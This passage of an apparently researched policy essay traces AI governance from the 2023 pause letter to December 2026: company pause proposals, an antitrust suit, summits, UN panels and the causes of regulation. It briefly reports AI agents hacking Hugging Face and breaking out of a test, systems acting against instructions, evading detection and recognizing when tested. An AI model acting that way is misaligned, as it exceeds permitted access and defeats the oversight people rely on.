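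Nobody had agreed on what would end the pause. The letter asked for at least six months but didn't specify who would decide whether a model was safe, and no one knew how to prove that beyond a reasonable doubt. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, noted that the early calls for a moratorium were not linked to tests for dangerous abilities, and proposed linking pauses to such tests. If a model failed one, its developer would pause the relevant work, other developers would do the same, and all of them would resume once they had adequate safeguards. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93 percent thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. But this kind of pause depends on good tests. Anthropic had made a similar promise about its own work, and dropped it in February 2026 after some of its tests had given ambiguous results.

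### Protests and the superintelligence statement

Protest groups kept calling for a pause after the companies had ignored the demand. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wanted a treaty to halt training of the most powerful systems until developers knew how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. Its members demonstrated outside company offices and before the international summits, usually in small numbers. Members of another group, Stop AI, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and in September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The protests did not visibly change the companies' plans.

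In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter statement. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement avoided two weaknesses of the 2023 letter by exempting ordinary AI products and setting a condition for lifting the ban. It did not specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how to tell in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence.

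### The companies take up the idea

Eight months later, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's June 2026 report was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. In a test of how much a model can speed up a small training program, Claude made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

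Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked the model for a next step. A second copy of Claude, given the outcome of the researcher's work, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20 percent of the time.

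In the report, Anthropic asked only for the option to pause, though some commentators read it as a call to stop at once. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 letter, called the report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned coding tools used under human supervision. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought Anthropic was exaggerating how close self-improvement was. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes both reactions. Their doubts have looked weaker since November, when Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, though it based that claim partly on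 forecasts.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI research. A copy saved that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison later put the number at 1,324. By one rough count based on LinkedIn figures, the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of those at Google's AI operations. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

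The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Soares complained that the wording played down the danger, while thezvi thought this restraint made so many senior people willing to sign. Both were probably right. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

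The requests became more urgent in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a way to pace development. On 12 September Amodei wrote that companies must now improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day, but Trump rejected the calls.

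| Proposal | Trigger | Verification | Role of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Immediate | Required, with no method given | Impose a moratorium if laboratories did not stop quickly |
| Anthropic's report, June 2026 | Still to be agreed | Must exist before a pause | Help build a system for coordination |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None yet | Develop the tools first | The United States supports an international effort |
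| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Immediate, because AI is speeding up its own development | Evaluators inside each company | Require evaluators everywhere, permit companies to coordinate, and negotiate abroad |

The 2023 signatories wanted companies to stop first and then work out the rules. Anthropic's report and "Pacing the Frontier" put building the tools first, which gives rivals more reason to trust one another but offers no protection if a dangerous model is built before the tools are ready. Amodei's plan is a compromise, since a company can admit evaluators without waiting for a treaty. He still rejects a full pause. In November he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a law that included speed limits on self-improvement. The draft SAFE AI Act would give a regulator power to impose limits of that kind.

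Companies can also pause training for their own reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to do so while they investigated their models' unauthorized hacking, though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models.

### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public replies to Amodei amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

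The four companies had publicly supported the same goal but had not announced a common limit on their models. The lawsuit could still discourage them from discussing one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The 2023 signatories had not mentioned this legal problem, although they were asking competitors to hold back better products together. A limit set by law would largely avoid it.

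### Whose interests a slowdown serves

A leading AI company has a reason to want its competitors to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace while Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for that sale on 1 June, days after investors valued it at $965 billion. It published its report on self-improvement on 4 June and released two more powerful models on 9 June. Fudan University argues that evidence of danger also serves as advertising, since the same figures show investors how capable the company's models are.

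The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not explain everything. A binding limit would reduce the leading companies' sales as well as their rivals', and Anthropic has let outside evaluators in without waiting for other companies. Researchers who own no shares in these companies have also been asking for a pause since 2023. How a company responds to proposed rules is more useful evidence. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that wants a verified slowdown has little reason to oppose such audits.

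### What the 2023 letter contributed

The 2023 letter came before the later proposals but mostly did not lead to them. Anthropic based its June 2026 report on its own measurements. The events that Axios credits with building support for a slowdown all happened in 2026: Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos's hacking skills, its June report and the attack on Hugging Face. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" called it the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable, and Amodei mentions the 2023 proposal only to reject it.

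The companies had also considered the idea before the letter appeared. The letter quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased computation, and added, "We agree. That point is now." When OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" more than three years later, it still referred to "some point in the future".

The letter did help in a more limited way, by making a pause a familiar idea. The arguments over it also showed what a serious proposal would have to explain, especially how to verify compliance and when to resume. The institute and the protest groups kept raising the subject when few politicians wanted to hear about it. But once AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test, people inside the companies would probably have asked for a way to slow down even without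 the letter.

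## The proposed international agency and the AI summits

If companies in several countries agreed to slow down, somebody would have to check that they complied. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and three weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. By December 2026 governments had held four AI summits, founded a scientific panel and signed several declarations, but no international agency could inspect an AI model or stop a company from releasing one.

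### What OpenAI and Guterres had in mind

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Sam Altman and two of his co-founders, describes an authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could:

- inspect AI systems
- require audits
- test whether systems met safety standards
- restrict how widely a company deployed a system
- set the level of security a company had to maintain.

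The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make such an agency workable. They also suggested that the agency might limit how much the most advanced systems could improve each year. It would leave smaller projects alone, and each country would decide what an AI may say. Companies would first adopt some of the agency's likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would follow.

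On 12 June Guterres said he was "favorable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA, but pointed out that only member states could create one (Inquirer Business, *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, 2023). In July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (Guterres, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The IAEA sends inspectors, the aviation body writes technical standards for governments to apply, and the climate panel reviews research, so a government could agree with Guterres while wanting only a body that reviews research.

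### Why governments kept these powers

Inspection was probably the hardest power to grant. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and inspectors would need access to unreleased models and secret methods. In September 2026 the White House tried to delay British testers' access to new American models. If it hesitates to share models with a close ally, it is unlikely to let an agency with Chinese members inspect American laboratories.

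An international agency with the power to limit AI development would have let foreign officials hold back American companies. A treaty granting that power would normally need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, and Congress had not even passed a domestic licensing law. International standards were less threatening because governments could choose how to apply them, but in 2023 nobody knew what a model should have to do to meet them.

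Guterres gave the Security Council three reasons why AI would be harder to govern than earlier technologies. Powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field, and AI tools could move around the world "leaving very little trace", unlike nuclear material. OpenAI's idea of tracking computing power would only partly solve the last problem. An agency could plausibly monitor who trains the largest models, but anyone with the finished weights can copy them onto ordinary storage and take them elsewhere.

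OpenAI's plan also offered little to countries without leading AI companies. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology as well as checking that it isn't used for weapons, whereas OpenAI wanted its agency to focus on existential risk. Guterres wanted the UN body to also help countries benefit from AI. At later meetings, access to computing power became one of the main demands of poorer countries.

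### From Bletchley to Delhi

The governments at Bletchley in November 2023 agreed on a declaration about severe risks and on a shared review of the science. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and governments agreed to link their testing institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, and no agreed thresholds followed.

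French President Emmanuel Macron named the third meeting, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. He used it to promote €109 billion of investment in AI in France. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that gave little space to catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

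India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was mainly about spreading AI and its benefits. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced plans to spend roughly $100 billion on AI infrastructure. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration, but Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the US administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

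The agenda changed for a good reason. Most countries use AI models built by foreign companies, so their governments have more to gain from discussing access than from discussing frontier training runs. But a summit for more than 80 countries is a poor place to negotiate rules for perhaps ten companies. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the meetings still relied on informal structures, agendas set by each host and a temporary secretariat, which limited their long-term effect on policy. They recommend two tracks of participation, a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that work on frontier AI can continue while the public summits grow. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and hosts have been announced through 2028.

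### The International AI Safety Report

The review that governments commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, provide the secretariat. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The writers considered the comments but had full control over the text, so no government could veto a sentence. The list of those that nominated experts includes China but not the United States, which took part in the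 first edition.

The writers also narrowed the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. The report thus stayed closer to Bletchley's original concerns than the later summits did.

The International AI Safety Report is mainly useful for giving officials in different countries the same summary of the evidence. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The report can inform that choice, but it does not recommend policies. Its writers review existing research and have no right to examine an unreleased model or demand a company's records.

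A yearly report also dates quickly. The February edition said AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Mythos Preview made that look out of date within two months. The report also found that models had become more likely to recognize when someone was testing them, so a test before release could miss a dangerous ability. International inspectors would have the same problem, whatever their legal powers.

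### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Guterres's advisory group considered an agency but did not recommend one for the time being in its final report of September 2024. The group thought states might need an institution with powers to verify and enforce if the risks grew more serious. Its immediate recommendations included a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which UN members endorsed that month in the Global Digital Compact.

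The General Assembly created the two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They summarize research on AI's risks, benefits and effects in a yearly report, but are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The first is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body covers military uses of AI.

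The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach.

The panel has at least given scientists a recognized voice at the UN. Bengio, who also co-chairs it, told the Security Council in September that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Agreed rules are further off. On 24 November Guterres told the Council that governments "must use" the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails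 for AI* (2026). His appeal suggests that the first year had not produced them.

### The agency returns to the agenda

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission revived part of the 2023 proposal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and into real computer systems. The signatories wanted compulsory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and a study of a possible international institution. The institution would set standards, make verification possible, and convene governments when models passed certain capability thresholds. Unlike the agency OpenAI proposed, it would have no stated power to restrict a model.

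Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the United States and China, an institution could write standards but could not inspect most of the companies that mattered.

At the Security Council on 23 September, the US representative, Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology blocs that force countries to take sides, and urged governments to promote open-source models. China does not object to international bodies as such, since it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, in July 2025, but it would probably object to one that American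 allies designed.

Altman and Dario Amodei also spoke, and both asked for international cooperation. Altman wanted common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. His list was more modest than OpenAI's in 2023. Amodei wanted governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and to build systems for verifying what models can do. Starting narrow is sensible because governments can accept such a ban without giving up anything they openly say they want. Checking compliance would still require access to models and laboratories.

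### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

Macron tried a different approach in November by having governments and companies sign the same text. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) initially listed six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

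Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security agree to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Including those stages is useful because the EU's AI Act may not cover them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to work on sharing information about serious incidents.

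CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. It has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". National authorities are to oversee compliance, so a company's obligations still depend on where it operates. Britain, France and Japan, which were missing in September, signed this time, but the declaration does not propose an international institution, only exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help.

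Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants wanted shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. Such pools could give those countries a reason to support the safety measures. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press members to meet the deadline.

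The British government may have a better opportunity in 2027, when it will chair the G20, a group of large economies. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards. The G20 can bargain more easily than the whole UN because it is smaller, but it would still need agreement from the two members that matter most, the United States and China.

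### A first step or a substitute

None of the bodies that governments have created has the main powers OpenAI described:

| Body or proposal | Inspect models | Set common standards | Restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposed agency, 2023 | Yes | Would test compliance with them | Yes |
| AI summits | No | Voluntary declarations only | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | No |
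| UN scientific panel | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | Can discuss them | No |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No, but developers promise some support for outside evaluators | Signatories promise to develop them | No, but developers promise to be able to shut down their own models |
| Institution suggested in September 2026 | Would "enable verification" | Yes | Not stated |

People who see the scientific panels as a first step can point out that governments need to agree on what the danger is before they can agree on rules. In a related argument, Leicht said in 2024 that creating national testing institutes provokes less opposition than regulation does, and that the institutes build expertise and credibility that governments can use when a danger becomes more concrete. By this reasoning, Bengio's appearance before the Security Council was an early benefit of this approach.

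The opposing worry is that panels let governments look busy while they avoid harder commitments, because ministers can refer difficult questions to a yearly report or meeting. The UN's actions give this some support, since members took up the panel and the Dialogue and left the agency for later.

The panels probably did not displace anything, though. The United States voted against the membership of a panel that cannot make recommendations, and would surely have opposed an inspectorate. That vote also weakens the case for the panels as a first step, because the main obstacle is a dispute over who should control AI, which better evidence may not settle. More reports would not give an agency what it most lacks, which is access to models and a reliable way to detect cheating. Joint testing by national institutes and shared incident reports would bring governments closer to having both. Incident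 reporting is the easiest place to start, because Bengio, Altman and the signatories of the September statement and the Paris Call all support some version of it.

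## How much would have happened without the alarm of 2023

Governments might have started holding AI summits even if nobody had warned of catastrophe, because ChatGPT had turned AI into an important industry and ministers want to meet the leaders of such industries. The other measures that followed 2023 might also have happened anyway. The warnings probably explain why governments took up the risk of losing control of AI, and why some of them gained early access to models, but they explain much less of the general rush to regulate AI.

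### Three causes in eleven weeks

ChatGPT's commercial success drew investment and made ministers want a domestic AI industry. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, could plainly do things that earlier models could not, such as pass difficult professional exams. Well-known researchers and executives publicly warned that such systems might cause a catastrophe. The pause letter came eight days after GPT-4 and the extinction statement eleven weeks after. Between the letter and the statement, Britain announced its taskforce, the White House called in the heads of four AI companies, and Altman testified to the Senate. A government that acted in May could have been responding to ChatGPT's success, GPT-4's abilities or the warnings.

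*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction drove the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings were partly a result of ChatGPT, they could still have changed what governments did, because ministers who saw only a popular chatbot might have decided that AI was helpful and easy to control.

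The Paris summit of 2025 suggests that without the alarm of 2023, better AI products alone would not have made governments cautious. By then the products were more capable and more popular than in 2023, but fewer leaders were talking about catastrophe, and Macron used the meeting to promote investment. Mythos did alarm American officials in 2026, but it posed an obvious threat to their own computer networks, which GPT-4 had not done.

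Even the rules on loss of control, which are the most likely to have come from the warnings, could have had another source. OpenAI had let outsiders test whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and it described the test in a report when it released the model. An official could have learned of the concern from that report without reading an open letter.

### What was already under way

Besides the EU's AI Act, two American measures clearly predate the alarm of 2023. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress ordered the US standards agency to write its voluntary AI risk framework. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT's release. It did so mainly to slow China's military, though safety advocates later hoped to use control over chips to monitor large training runs.

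AI catastrophe was not a prominent concern in Washington before the surge. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University analyzed 63 federal AI strategy documents published between 2016 and 2020. He found little attention to events or statistics that pointed to social and ethical problems, compared with economic and geopolitical ones. The chip controls fit that pattern, and without the surge American policy would probably have stayed close to it for some time.

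In Europe, some of the people who raised the alarm in 2023 had been lobbying for years. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, recalls in Tech Policy Press that the institute warned the European Commission in August 2021 that its draft did not address general-purpose AI. He thinks ChatGPT made this gap politically impossible to ignore. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the final law as a hybrid built on a largely product-safety framework. Without the surge, safety advocates would have found it harder to persuade negotiators to accept special duties for the most powerful models.

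### Sunak's change of emphasis

Rishi Sunak's decisions are the best evidence that warnings changed what a government did, because his emphasis shifted within weeks. In late March 2023 his government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no new regulator. It announced the taskforce in April. On 24 May he met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from a polite discussion of economic opportunities to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit that autumn and got all three to agree to give the taskforce early access to their models.

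The declaration was presumably the extinction statement, but its organizers didn't publish that until six days after the meeting. Sunak may already have known about it, since they had collected signatures beforehand, or TIME's two anonymous sources may have mixed up separate conversations. A joint statement from the day of the meeting, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), supports the main point. In it, Sunak and the executives said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as UKTN (2023) reported at the time.

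On 12 June Sunak announced the access deal at a London technology conference and said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about extreme risks. Leicht credits Sunak's repeated meetings with safety advocates for both the institute and the summit. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, also concludes that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and a supposed threat to humanity.

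Sunak also had ordinary political motives. He wanted Britain to lead in AI, and no other government was yet ahead on safety. The taskforce would have existed without the warnings, but it would probably have spent most of its money on British models and computing, and might never have asked American companies for access to their models.

### How Biden's order came about

The American order had more varied origins. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff who led the work, put AI last on a list of technology problems he wrote for a colleague in early 2021, according to a 2023 profile, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered problems such as unfair automated credit decisions. A federal privacy bill failed that year, which strengthened the view that Congress was too slow and the White House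 would have to act alone. Some further action on AI was therefore already likely before ChatGPT appeared.

In spring 2023 Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and his colleagues warned Reed that new tools would soon instantly find holes in computer code and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting hardened his views, but he was mostly worried that people would no longer be able to tell what was real. He acknowledged concern about homemade biological weapons but said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do". Reed told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog. Former president Barack Obama, who helped draft the executive order, raised national security, bias and discrimination, as Landers and Barr (2023) reported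 in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*.

The requirement to report large training runs seems to have come from other people. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarizes a Politico investigation, which found that RAND helped draft the order, including the reporting requirements. RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, which had worried about catastrophic AI risk for years. This evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't show that RAND persuaded Biden to sign the order. Still, the reporting requirement fits Open Philanthropy's concerns much better than it fits what Reed said in interviews. Reed may have talked about scams because voters understand them more easily than rogue AI.

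Biden would probably have signed an order on AI even if nobody had warned of catastrophe, and its passages on civil rights, fake images and the government's own use of AI might have been much the same. The reporting rule would have been harder to get, because it depended on specialists who already knew what to ask for and a White House worried enough about powerful models to listen to them.

The July pledges came out of the same effort. In May the White House told the heads of OpenAI, Google's parent company, Microsoft and Anthropic to come back in a month with ideas for rules. The extinction statement came several weeks later, so it can't have prompted the talks, though the pause letter might have.

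### Places and subjects with less alarm

China had less public debate about extinction in 2023, but it regulated chatbots before any Western government did. Its regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April and final ones in July, mostly about what content the systems may generate. So the new products were enough to make a government act, and it chose what the rules covered based on its existing political worries.

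*AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), which applies Kingdon's framework to six Gulf countries, describes a gentler approach of "soft" measures tied to national development plans such as Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), an analysis of Swedish newspaper opinion articles, found preliminary signs that academics led the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. Neither comparison is strong, because the Gulf states differ from Britain and the United States in almost every relevant way, and Swedish politicians could leave AI legislation to Brussels.

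Comparing subjects within one country is more useful. Congress failed to pass either an AI licensing law or a general privacy law, and privacy involves little talk of catastrophe. The warnings about AI were evidently not enough to overcome whatever keeps Congress from regulating technology. Where legislators did act, older kinds of rules, such as Colorado's AI law and the EU's high-risk requirements, have since held up less well than rules about frontier models. Fear of catastrophe may have protected the frontier rules, but they also affect far fewer businesses, which may explain some of the difference.

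### What officials reused in 2026

If the measures of 2023 had lasted, officials should have used them when they returned to the subject in 2026. American officials reused the testing agreements more than Biden's order. Trump's June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of testing. They only have to consult the standards institute that houses CAISI, and the order does not mention CAISI. It also drops Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. Instead, the NSA's director decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

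The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that independent assessors be used and that the standards institute publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. The second proposal would restore some of the institute's role under Biden.

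In practice there was more continuity. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) concluded from a leaked draft of the order that it mostly added coordination to CAISI's existing testing agreements. According to Reuters, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help run CAISI, so the White House was taking control of the center before it wrote the order.

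Even this voluntary plan nearly failed. In May Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, after his former adviser David Sacks phoned him. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing. One source said the order was "just something doomers wanted". The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the version Trump signed in June gave it 30.

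It is hard to know how much the existing center helped. The NSA was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, so it could probably have tested later models for hacking skills without the center. The agency had less reason to develop tests for biology or loss of control.

### What academic studies can establish

Since ChatGPT's release, several academics have applied Kingdon's policy window to AI. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat ChatGPT as a focusing event, a sudden event that draws attention to a problem, and argue that it further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. Others have studied political language without relying on Kingdon. *Post-GPT Policy*, by Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, combines computer analysis with close reading to follow the discussion of risk in EU policy documents and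 news articles. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI changed very little from 2020 to 2024 and that ChatGPT had little impact on them, according to a summary of their study published by CAIS (2026), a German center for internet research.

That finding and Cheung's account of Britain could both be right, although they look inconsistent. The Parliament was already working on a law when ChatGPT appeared, and its members had established ways of talking about AI. Sunak's government had made fewer commitments and could change direction more easily.

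These studies are fairly weak evidence about causes. They rely heavily on published documents, where the reasons officials gave were not always their real ones. A researcher who starts by calling ChatGPT a focusing event has assumed part of the answer. Comparing language before and after a date is more rigorous, but it can't separate the effects of the product from those of the warnings when both arrived in the same spring. The ideal study would compare two similar governments, only one of which had heard the warnings, but no such pair seems to exist. The next best evidence would be internal drafts from before and after meetings like Sunak's.

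### The eight cases compared

The third column of this table shows how strong the evidence is that the warnings of 2023, rather than the new products, caused each measure. The grades are rough, and a reasonable person could move several of them up or down a step.

| Case | Prior origin | Evidence that the warnings caused it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | Companies' own tests; a British taskforce meant partly to build national capability | Strong for Britain, moderate elsewhere | Active, without power to block a release; the American center has lost independence |
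| Company pledges and scaling policies | Work by ARC Evals and safety researchers | Weak for Anthropic's first policy, strong for the spread to other companies | Common, but with weaker promises to stop |
| US licensing and Biden's order | Blueprint of 2022 for the order; no developed licensing plan | Moderate for licensing and the reporting rule, weak for the rest of the order | No licensing law; order revoked; informal federal control of some releases |
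| Binding laws | EU proposal of 2021 | Weak for the EU Act as a whole, moderate for its systemic-risk duties and the state laws | In force in the EU and California; New York follows in January 2027 |
| Official language | Researchers' writing on loss of control | Strong, because later texts repeat wording from 2023 | Loss of control is in statutes, but "safety" has gone from many names |
| Public money | General AI research budgets | Moderate for Britain's first £100 million, weak for the increase of 2026 | Growing in Britain, still small in the United States |
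| Call for a pause | OpenAI's earlier suggestion of a future limit on computation | Weak for the company proposals of 2026 | No general pause; several company heads want a slowdown |
| International agency | Existing bodies such as the IAEA | Strong for the proposal and the Safety Report, moderate for the UN panel | No agency; summits and panels continue |

Without the alarm, governments would probably still have had the AI Act, the chip controls, some kind of executive order from Biden, and company pledges on fake images and security. They would probably not have had government testing institutes with early access to models, compulsory reports on training runs, or a summit devoted to severe risks. Some of these measures would have come anyway after Mythos appeared in April 2026. The alarm may therefore have given the testing institutes a head start of about two and a half years.

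### What the surviving measures share

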